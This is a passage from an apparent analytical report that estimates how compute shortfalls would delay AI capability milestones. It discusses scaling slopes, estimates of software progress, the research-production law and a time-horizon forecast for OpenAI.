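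Llama 3.1 is the outlier, with a lower slope. Ho and colleagues say they are more suspicious of its estimate but have no strong reason to exclude it. Training all its sizes on the same text might partly explain the lower slope, but Meta did the same with Llama 2. Falling returns at larger scales would also be expected to lower the slope in the newest and largest family. With four models per family, noise is another plausible explanation.

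Converting index gains into horizons lets us compare the two studies. The Llama 3.1 slope implies that ten times as much compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, which matches the result from Whitfill and colleagues. The match is less impressive because both studies used Llama 3.1. The older model families imply larger gains, of 4.6 and 5.5 times.

### What the slopes imply for delay

These slopes offer a way to estimate the delay from a one-off loss without knowing the rate of software progress. The loss costs a certain number of index units, and the delay is the time the index normally takes to rise by that amount:

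delay = (index units lost) / (index units gained per year)

Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The table uses 0.55 and a tenfold reduction in training compute.

| Model family | Index gain per 10× compute | Horizon multiplier per 10× compute | Delay from a one-off 10× loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.41 | 4.6× | 9 months |
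| Llama 2 | 0.46 | 5.5× | 10 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 2.8× | 6 months |

The range of 6 to 10 months fits the earlier estimates from L / r, which were 10 months if software improves 3× a year and 7 months if it improves 10×. The two methods are the same calculation in different units, so they should agree if the inputs are right. Both assume that software progress continues on schedule after the loss and that compute growth returns to its old rate.

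The slopes also change the distance to a milestone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the public ECI, so one unit equals about 24 points. The average slope of the three families therefore gives about 9 ECI points per OOM (range 7 to 11). At 9 points per OOM, a score of 180 is about 1.5 OOMs beyond the September 2026 leader, compared with 1.18 if software progress is assumed to be 3× a year. The difference could mean that software has improved faster than 3× a year, or that Llama models gain less from compute than frontier models do.

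### GPT-5 and the year of little growth

GPT-5, released in 2025, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, its predecessor in the GPT line, but still outperformed it. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to continue that pattern.

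The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with the expectation that capability follows training compute. Ho and colleagues score GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. At the average Llama slope, a developer relying on compute alone would have needed about 28 times as much of it to achieve that gain.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a change in *post-training*, the stages after pre-training in which developers teach the model to use what it has learned. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New techniques for reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match what had previously taken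 $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

More than one company made this gain. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than 3 times its training compute. At the 5× annual growth rate of the largest runs, compute would have risen 56-fold over the same period. In a later newsletter post, Epoch AI also observes that capabilities rose over a year with little growth in training compute, and considers better data a likelier explanation than new methods that help only at scale.

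None of this contradicts the assumption, because effective compute includes software efficiency. A technique that cuts the compute needed for pre-training tenfold counts as one OOM of software progress, and capability rises accordingly. But the assumption is hard to disprove from the frontier record alone, because any gain without extra compute counts as software progress by definition, whatever its cause. The within-family tests therefore matter more than their small samples might suggest.

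There is also direct evidence that larger pre-training runs were still improving capability. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, fits a scaling relationship to eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and its scores matched or exceeded the fitted trend. GPT-4.5 disappointed people because post-training could by then produce the same improvement with far fewer resources.

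Epoch AI expected the exception to be brief. Post-training compute could grow quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months, while it was a small part of the total. Once it makes up most of the total, tripling it takes about as much additional compute as tripling the whole run. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought those growth rates could not last much more than a year, and that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, though shortages of good data or training tasks might prevent this.

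Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the experiment compute to apply new training techniques at GPT-4.5's scale. If so, halving the compute for GPT-5's final training run might have delayed the model very little, while halving OpenAI's experiment compute could have delayed it a lot.

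### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

Much of the post-training for reasoning models is *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers can also use more compute at run time (*inference* compute) by letting the model think for longer before it answers. Both raise scores, but the improvement per FLOP differs between RL, inference and pre-training.

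Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, estimated these exchange rates in October 2025 from the charts that OpenAI published with o1 and o3, its first reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more run-time compute raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%. The RL curve was half as steep, so the same gain would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. Similarly, o3's score rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more RL compute.

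According to earlier estimates, 1,000 times more run-time compute improves capability about as much as 100 times more training compute. Ord estimated that matching this gain with RL takes 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Each order of magnitude of pre-training compute is therefore worth about 1.5 orders of magnitude of run-time compute or 3 of RL compute.

Developers could nevertheless scale up RL with little extra compute at first, because they started from so little. If RL is 1% of total training compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by 9%. By July 2025, xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 showed RL using about as much compute as pre-training. From that point, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by about 5.5.

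At that point the gain per OOM of training compute depends on how a developer divides it. Suppose RL and pre-training each use half of a run's compute, and the total grows tenfold. If all the new compute goes to either one, its share grows from half the original total to 9.5 times that total, a factor of 19. On Ord's figures, the gain is equivalent to 1.28 OOMs of pre-training if the new compute goes to pre-training, and 0.43 OOMs if it goes to RL. A formula with a single k for "training compute" averages over such choices, and the average can change from year to year.

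Ord's numbers are rough because he read the slopes off company charts, some with no numbers on the compute axis, and relied heavily on one competition. His estimate also seems to conflict with Epoch AI's statement a month earlier that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, but the two may be measuring different things. Ord attributes most of the benefit of RL to the longer reasoning it makes possible and counts that benefit towards run-time compute, while Epoch AI appears to count it towards post-training. A developer whose additional RL also leads to longer reasoning would see the larger gain, but would use more compute for every answer.

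The record does not settle the question either. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times faster than before. It notes that heavier RL, more run-time compute and longer reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so the data cannot show how much each contributed. One of its four measures, based on the machine-learning puzzles of WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

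Run-time compute can make up for some lost training compute. Suppose a developer is one OOM short and gives each task ten times more run-time compute. By Ord's exchange rate, this recovers two thirds of an OOM, leaving a shortfall of 0.33 OOMs. If effective compute grows 1.18 OOMs a year, the delay drops from about 10 months to a little over 3.

Extra run-time compute can make up for a shortfall in training compute only if the developer would not have used that run-time compute anyway. The developer also has to pay for the extra thinking on every task, whereas it pays for training once, and a shortage of chips would make run-time compute scarce too. The substitution therefore helps most with milestones that need a single demonstration, such as the first proof of a particular theorem, and much less with those that require cheap and widespread use, such as an automated coder that a company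 can afford to run all day.

### Pre-training loss in 2026

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports how well the company's models predict text before any post-training, which bears on whether pre-training still yields gains. It measures this by *log-perplexity*, the average error in predicting the next piece of text, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models have fallen below 0.8. OpenAI also links particular levels to new abilities, but that concerns thresholds rather than the average trend.

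*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the series, which covers 13 models and uses held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the data as confirmation from a closed lab that pre-training has not stalled.

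The slow early period fits the history of compute. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite being almost three years apart. For most of that time, the best models used barely more training compute than GPT-4 and improved through post-training. If OpenAI then returned to larger pre-training runs, the loss would fall faster, as it did.

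The data cannot show whether loss follows the logarithm of compute, because Cotra and colleagues fitted their lines against release dates. If loss fell by a fixed amount per OOM of effective compute, a sevenfold acceleration would mean seven times as many OOMs a year. Larger runs could account for some of that increase, and better methods or data for the rest. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI mainly credits long-term investment in research and compute, and AI automation only in part. The article does not separate research from compute, and estimating a delay would require knowing each one's share.

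The set of held-out text is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the series may not correct for this. Comparing Microsoft's models with OpenAI's avoids the token problem, because Microsoft used the same text and split it the same way. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If both companies also published the training compute behind those two models, readers could see how much the companies' software efficiency differs. Publishing it for all 13 OpenAI models would allow a direct test of the logarithmic assumption at the frontier.

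## How fast software progress runs and how much it depends on compute

When compute growth slows, most of the remaining growth comes from software. An estimate of delay therefore depends largely on how fast software improves and whether it would improve as fast with less compute.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

The 3× figure comes from a 2024 paper by Epoch AI researchers, who analysed hundreds of language models published between 2012 and 2023. Most later estimates are higher. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, collected them in the February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post that gives the best guess of 10× a year.

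| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range given | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI paper, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 0.48 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2× to 37× | 0.55 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× | 0.78 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× | 1.00 |
| Ho and colleagues, simple regression | 20× | 7× to 40× | 1.30 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1.00 |

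All the rows except the last mainly reflect pre-training, because companies publish little about the compute they use for post-training. Ho's guess covers both, but he had only scattered figures for post-training. He says his guess might change from one day to the next.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates into a newer, lower figure of 2.5× a year, but the figure's main input is the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond. A company that needs less compute to run its models can serve more customers with the same chips. This saving doesn't increase the effective compute of its next training run, so it doesn't belong in r.

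### Why the estimates scatter

Each model in such a study needs a release date, a capability score and a figure for training compute. Companies often keep the compute secret, and benchmarks no longer separate models well once scores are near the top, so few models can be compared over several years.

With so few models, one pair can produce an absurd estimate of software progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If software improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. More likely, the two companies had different methods all along.

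Other researchers fit an equation to all the models at once. They usually work out software progress as whatever compute leaves unexplained:

software progress = (capability gained per year / capability gained per OOM) − compute growth

The result depends heavily on the capability gained per OOM. The Llama families gave 7 to 11 ECI points per OOM, and the index has been rising 14 points a year. At 11 points per OOM, effective compute must be growing 14 / 11 = 1.27 OOMs a year. Subtracting 0.70 for compute leaves 0.57 for software progress, or 3.7× a year. At 7 points, the remainder is 1.30, or 20× a year. The slopes from three families of one company's models therefore give a range of growth rates that covers most of the central estimates in the table.

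Whitfill and colleagues used this method with the time horizon instead of the index. They estimated 3.5×, but the upper end of their interval is more than ten times that.

Parker Whitfill also objected to an assumption in one of Ho's own papers, that all labs have equally good software at any given date. If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, the paper's equation attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute and underestimates software progress. If labs with little compute tend to publish only their unusually efficient models, the equation overestimates it. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating and reports that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate. If the true rate were nine times slower than an estimate of 3× a year, software would improve by only about 13% a year.

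Ho still thinks several-fold progress a year is likely, because quite different methods support this. His comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which avoids most of the statistics, implies 2× to 5× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes a similar range, 2× to 6×. For frontier training, 3× seems a reasonable low value and 10× a reasonable middle value, but both are uncertain.

### The research-production law

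All of these estimates describe years in which compute grew quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and software, since some gains credited to software may have needed the extra compute. Better methods come from experiments, most of which run on the same kinds of chips as the final training run.

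Whitfill and colleagues describe the link with a law that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency, A, improves. E is experiment compute, and λ sets how much research speeds up when E increases. If λ is 0.4, ten times the experiment compute makes research 2.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. With constant experiment compute, efficiency would grow by the same percentage every year if β were zero, but that percentage shrinks as A rises when β is positive.

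Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. In OOMs a year, the top grows at λ times the growth of E, and the bottom at β times the growth of A. Setting them equal gives

software progress = (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute

If experiment compute has been growing 5× a year, like training compute, and software 3× a year, then λ/β is 0.48 / 0.70, or 0.68. If experiment compute growth slowed to 2× a year, software progress would eventually slow to 0.68 × 0.30 = 0.21 OOM a year, or 1.6×.

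On the day that compute growth slows, the developer has as many chips and equally good software as the day before, so its research is just as fast. Research slows only later, as each improvement makes the next one harder and the supply of chips no longer grows fast enough to compensate. Whitfill and colleagues say that the gap between the current rate of progress and the long-run rate halves within months, and that the halving would take slightly longer in a slowdown.

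That may be too quick. With λ at 0.4 and the growth rates above, the gap would at first have a halving time of 13 months, which would lengthen towards two and a half years as software slowed. With λ at 1, the halving time would start at 5 months and lengthen towards a year. A developer whose compute growth slows could therefore see nearly normal software progress for a year or more, and it would be a mistake to conclude from this that software does not need compute.

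If compute were frozen, software progress would keep slowing. With λ at 0.4, it would fall from 3× a year to 1.7× after about a year and a half, and to 1.4× after about three years. The first order of magnitude of software gains would take 4.4 years instead of 2.1.

### Researchers as a second input

The law leaves out researchers, although a company can partly make up for missing chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Whitfill and colleagues also give a version with researchers as a second input. For OpenAI, that version uses earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill, in which researchers have about 67% of the weight and experiment compute 33%, and λ/β is about 0.95.

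Suppose OpenAI's staff grows 2.3× a year (0.37 OOM), a rate that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes from Ho and Whitfill. If experiment compute grows 5×, software progress is

0.95 × (0.33 × 0.70 + 0.67 × 0.37) = 0.45 OOM a year

This works out to software progress of about 2.9× a year, close to the 2024 estimate. If experiment compute froze while hiring continued, the long-run rate would fall by about half, to 0.23 OOM (1.7×) a year. With the slower staff growth of 1.6× a year that Whitfill and colleagues use, software progress would be 2.2× a year without the freeze and 1.3× with it.

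The effect of a compute shortfall on software progress depends partly on its cause. A company that has plenty of money but can't get chips can keep hiring, while one whose investors have pulled out will probably hire fewer people too. Whitfill and colleagues consider it plausible that growth in compute and staff would slow together, since the same investment pays for both. In that case, the simple law that leaves out researchers gives roughly the right answer.

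AI systems that do research also need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this run-time compute as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour, experiments, data and training compute. How much each one limits progress depends on how easily the others can replace it. A company that relies on thousands of AI agents to write its experiments could lose research labour and experiments at once if its chip supply fell.

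### How strongly research responds to compute

The exponent λ is an elasticity, and modellers have had to choose its value without much direct evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates how AI progress changes as AI takes over more of the research, uses about 0.4, based on a poll of AI researchers. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) both use 0.5. The two papers don't provide independent support for 0.5, because Gan wrote both and presents the value as an assumption for a worked scenario. Gan's elasticity also applies to the speed of capability research as a whole, not to software alone.

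| Elasticity | Research speed after a fourfold cut in compute | Research speed after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 57% of normal | 40% of normal |
| 0.5 | 50% of normal | 32% of normal |

The difference between the two values is small compared with the uncertainty about software progress. Both imply that a cut in compute slows research by a much smaller percentage, presumably because researchers drop the least useful experiments first.

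An elasticity of 0.4 describes only the immediate effect of losing compute. Suppose a developer loses 90% of its R&D compute at once, and its compute then resumes growing 5× a year. Its research at first runs at 40% of normal speed, so its software falls behind the baseline. Its research then gradually speeds up, because the improvements it has left to find are easier than those left on the baseline. In the long run its software improves at the old rate but stays λ/β = 0.68 OOM behind.

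The total shortfall is then 1.68 OOMs, and dividing by growth of 1.18 OOMs per year gives a delay of 17 months. This equals the delay in compute, as in Gan's model. It does not depend on λ/β, because a higher ratio raises the shortfall and the growth rate in the same proportion. The lag builds up slowly, so a milestone due on the day of the loss would come about 13 months late, and only distant milestones would be delayed by the full 17 months.

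### Methods that work better at larger scale

Compute can also affect software progress without any change in research, if the methods a developer already has work better in larger training runs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such methods by training small language models. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that transformers began to replace in 2017. They trained both on the same web text, at sizes from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same prediction error.

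In the first version of the paper, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3×10^16. A later revision, with a reworked baseline, changes these figures to 7.9 and 29. The transformer's error falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

Most other improvements reduced the compute needed by nearly the same factor at every size. Gundlach and colleagues found this by undoing several changes that developers have made to transformers since 2017, such as how the model keeps track of word order. Most of the individual changes saved less than 2×, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement.

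Those small-scale gains are far smaller than the 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 reported in Epoch AI's 2024 paper. To see whether scale could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and got a total gain of about 3,360×. Two changes accounted for 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude: the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction, which meant training a model of a given size on more text. The first version of the paper extended the curves to 2×10^23 FLOP, where MIT FutureTech, the lab that ran the study, put the share at 91%.

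If this is right, much of the measured software progress came from using two ideas at ever larger scale. A transformer-based model whose compute grows 4.1× a year seems to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but gains nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size. A developer whose compute had stopped growing would not have got that 63%.

Suppose 0.21 of the 0.48 OOM of yearly software progress in the 2024 estimate came from scale in this way. If compute growth then fell from 5× to 2× a year, that part would shrink in proportion, to 0.09, and r, the rate of software progress, would drop to 0.36 OOM, or 2.3× a year. The drop would come as soon as growth in training runs slowed, without the lag in the research law.

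These numbers are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, with the LSTMs below 10^17, so the extrapolation covers about five OOMs. Ho calls it heroic, and adds that whether a method depends on scale may itself vary with scale. In the revised paper, changing the difference between the two fitted slopes by 25% either way, while keeping the curves fixed where the experiments took place, gives totals ranging from 485× to 35,860×. Few people have tried to train LSTMs well at large scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap.

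The finding also applies more to old estimates than to new ones. The 2024 estimate goes back to 2012 and includes the switch to transformers. Whitfill and colleagues and Ho and colleagues used recent models that are nearly all transformers, so the advantage over LSTMs can't inflate their results. The gains from newer methods could still depend on scale. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that better reinforcement-learning algorithms change how steeply performance rises with compute, but nobody has measured the effect in a frontier training run.

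Scale may matter for discovering methods as well as for using them. A method that helps only in large models looks useless in a small test, so a developer without spare compute may discard it. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale, so even promising ideas need large-scale tests. But researchers can get better at predicting large runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs that used a thousandth of its compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways around a compute bottleneck, including better extrapolation, experiments that use less compute, and a shift to research that needs fewer experiments.

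### Progress from better data

Another view is that most software progress comes from better training data. Ho finds the case for this hard to dismiss because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. At 10× a year, software efficiency would have risen about a million-fold between them.

The data changed much more. Early models learned from lightly filtered web pages. Developers now filter their text heavily, generate synthetic examples and pay experts to produce problems and solutions for tasks they want a model to do well. Beren Millidge, whose argument Ho follows, points to the money involved. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

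One way to make synthetic data is *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied, with about 3% of the training compute. Such figures overstate the gain because they usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also reduces the compute needed for catch-up progress, which means reaching a level that some model has already reached. It does little to get the best model to a new level, so it should count for less in r.

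*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online post from February 2026, tries to separate these sources. It estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than 10× since 2018. It checks this estimate against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. The post suggests that the largest factor could be better data, at 8×, with 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better algorithms and 2.5× from using chips more efficiently. The writer, who says he is no expert on training language models, offers this breakdown as a guess to show that the numbers can add up.

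Experiments on data support this view less. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which one new dataset saved about 10× in compute, while most older web datasets were within 3× of each other. A 10× gain is modest next to a million-fold one. They ran no data experiments themselves, however, and acknowledge that newer datasets could have a larger effect. Such pre-training tests also leave out the expert-written problems and reinforcement-learning tasks that developers buy for post-training.

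If data does drive most progress, a shortage of chips would probably hurt software less, because a company can pay doctors and programmers to write problems without using any chips. But developers need chips to generate synthetic data and to test which data works, and a company short of money would have to cut its data budget too. The AI Futures Project assumes that data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress rather than modelling data separately. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, guesses that modelling it separately would make timelines a bit longer.

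### Three cases for the remaining growth rate

The evidence allows three assumptions about software progress during a shortfall. It could continue as before, depend partly on compute, or follow compute completely. The table applies these assumptions to a baseline in which compute grows 5× a year and software 3×. The partial case assumes that half of software progress follows compute, roughly as in the version of the research law where staff grows 2.3× a year.

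| Software progress | Software growth if compute grows 2× a year | r | Delay to a milestone 3 OOMs away | Delay from a one-off 10× loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 0.48 OOM a year | 0.78 | 1.3 years | 10 months |
| Half follows compute | 0.34 OOM a year | 0.64 | 2.1 years | 14 months |
| Fully follows compute | 0.21 OOM a year | 0.51 | 3.4 years | 17 months |

The assumption about how much software progress depends on compute changes the delay by only 7 months for a one-off loss, but by a factor of more than two for a slowdown. The assumption matters more when software normally improves faster. If it normally improves 10× a year instead of 3×, the three delays in the slowdown are 0.5, 1.2 and 2.3 years.

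The table applies the long-run rates from the first day, which overstates the delay when software progress slows gradually. Under the research law with λ at 0.4, the delay in the bottom row of the slowdown falls from 3.4 years to about 2.4.

The cases differ most in a compute freeze. If half of software progress follows compute, r drops to 0.24 and a milestone 3 OOMs away comes 10 years late, compared with 3.7 years if software is unaffected. If all of it follows compute, r eventually falls to zero. Software still improves a little under the research law, but with λ at 0.4 the 3 OOMs would take almost 90 years. That figure assumes that only experiment compute ever improves software, so it is not a forecast, but it shows how much a forecast of a long freeze depends on this assumption.

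The best-fitting case depends on who is short of compute and why. A single company that loses chips while its competitors keep theirs can still copy published methods and hire researchers, so it probably falls between the top two rows. If the whole industry is short of chips but not of money, the middle row seems about right, because staff and data can keep growing. An industry-wide loss of funding would reduce experiments, hiring and data purchases together, which is closest to the bottom row.

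## A time-horizon forecast in which software progress follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues' time-horizon forecast for OpenAI assumes that all software progress depends on compute, the assumption that gives the longest delays. Their model is short enough to work through by hand.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model starts from two steady trends. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.61 / 7 = 0.52 OOM a year, or 3.3×. OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025, and its slope is nearly the same, so it grew about 3.3× a year as well.

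The model's first equation makes the horizon, H, depend only on effective compute:

H = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. In growth rates, the equation becomes

growth of H = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the horizon's elasticity, and nothing so far prevents it from changing as models improve.

Software efficiency A follows the research-production law with experiment compute E as the only input, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

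If training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting gives

growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

The horizon and compute both grew at constant exponential rates over the period, so γ must have been constant too, given a fixed λ/β. A constant γ means that F is a power law, a straight line on log-log axes. If F keeps that shape, horizon growth remains proportional to compute growth. If R&D compute grew at half its old rate, 0.26 OOM a year (1.8×) instead of 0.52, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

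The forecast doesn't need separate values for γ and λ/β, because the past gives their combined effect:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

For OpenAI the ratio in brackets is about 1, so the horizon doubles each time R&D compute doubles. The separate estimates of γ (0.45) and λ/β (0.95) give a ratio close to that, 0.45 × 1.95 = 0.89, which would give a doubling time of 7.9 months.

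In this model, each capability milestone corresponds to a given amount of R&D compute, so a delay in reaching that amount delays the milestone equally. A time horizon 74 times longer requires about 74 times the compute.

### The assumptions behind proportionality

Two steady trends cannot show that one causes the other. OpenAI's staff and its spending on data presumably also grew quickly over those years, and plotting either would produce a similar chart. The causal claim comes from the equations, which the Llama and Qwen comparison supports only modestly.

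The strongest assumption is that only experiment compute improves software. Extra research labour, including AI labour, then cannot speed up software progress. This rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress accelerates without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable and claim accuracy only until such an acceleration begins.

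They also assume that a developer benefits from new compute immediately, although training and releasing a model takes months. This should matter little for a delay measured in years, since the lag is the same in the baseline and the slower path.

The assumption of constant shares is easier to test. If training compute and experiment compute grow at different rates, the formula for effective compute growth is wrong by

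(experiment share − λ/β × training share) × (growth of C − growth of E)

The error is zero if either bracket is zero, and Whitfill and colleagues consider both conditions plausible. But elsewhere in the paper they put training at a tenth of R&D compute, which makes the first bracket 0.9 − 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.8. The formula is therefore accurate only if training and experiments grow together.

OpenAI's training compute and R&D compute may not have grown at the same rate. If its training compute grew 5× a year, like that of the largest runs in the industry, while its R&D compute grew 3.3×, the second bracket would be about 0.20. Effective compute would then have grown about 0.16 OOM a year faster than the 1.0 OOM in the formula. This difference in growth rates could not last, because training's share of R&D compute would rise from a tenth to more than half in about four years.

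A developer short of chips could use the same effect deliberately. It could double the size of its training run by cutting experiments from 90% to 80% of R&D compute. After allowing for slower software progress, it would gain about 0.25 OOM of effective compute, which would lengthen the horizon 1.3-fold. That equals a little under three months of progress on the seven-month trend, and the developer can do this only a few times.

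### OpenAI's past and planned compute

OpenAI doesn't publish a series for its R&D compute, so Whitfill and colleagues assembled one from the tax filings of OpenAI's non-profit and from Epoch AI's data. They left out the cost of serving customers, which they took to be zero in 2018 and 2022. To convert dollars into FLOP, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. They chose OpenAI because it had the longest record of both compute and time horizons.

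The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, reported by Efrati and Muppidi in *OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem*, a September 2025 article in The Information. It assumes that performance per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate throughout, and that after 2030 compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute growth slows after about 2028.

Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and they released a web tool that converts any other compute path into a horizon forecast. The method doesn't depend on OpenAI's plan, so a forecaster who expects a credit crunch in 2027 can enter a compute path that reflects it.

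### Why harder and more reliable milestones slip more

A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2029 on the old trend and in 2033 on OpenAI's projected compute. At 80% reliability, the delay is 7 years.

The trend dates are easy to reproduce. METR originally measured the 50% time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. A horizon of one working month is 74 times longer, or 6.2 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the trend reaches it in spring 2029. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that 80% horizons are roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. That adds 2.3 doublings, or 16 months, so the trend reaches an 80% horizon of one working month in the second half of 2030.

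| Milestone | Date on the seven-month trend | Delay in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One week at 50% | early 2028 | 2 years |
| One month at 50% | spring 2029 | 4 years |
| One month at 80% | late 2030 | 7 years |

All the delay comes from the period of slow growth. If compute growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2027, each year of progress on the old trend takes three years from then on. A milestone due at the start of 2028 is 2 years late, one due at the start of 2029 is 4 years late, and one due in mid-2030 is 7 years late. This simple path reproduces the delays in the table almost exactly, although the projection Whitfill and colleagues used stays near the old trend for longer and then flattens more.

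In the later part of the forecast, training compute grows at a third of its old rate, or 0.17 OOM a year. Improvements in performance per dollar would produce the same growth if spending stayed flat.

A higher reliability requirement lengthens the delay only because it moves the milestone further away. A developer that already has a one-month horizon at 50% reliability needs roughly five times more R&D compute to reach it at 80%. Getting that much would take 16 months at the old rate of compute growth and about four years at a third of that rate. The same holds for other added requirements, such as a longer task.

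### Adding researchers and diminishing returns

When Whitfill and colleagues let researchers contribute to software progress, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With their figures for OpenAI,

growth of effective compute = 1.31 × compute growth + 0.64 × staff growth

If compute grows by 0.52 OOM a year and staff by 1.6× a year (0.20 OOM), total growth is 0.81 OOM a year. Halving compute growth reduces the total to 0.47, a fall of about 42%, which is close to the paper's own rough figure. If staff instead grows by 2.3× a year, the fall is 37%.

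The correction is small because hiring affects only software, and most of the growth in effective compute comes from compute, either directly or through experiments. It would matter more if compute stopped growing entirely. In the main model the horizon would then eventually stop growing too, but with hiring at 1.6× a year it would still grow at about 16% of its normal rate.

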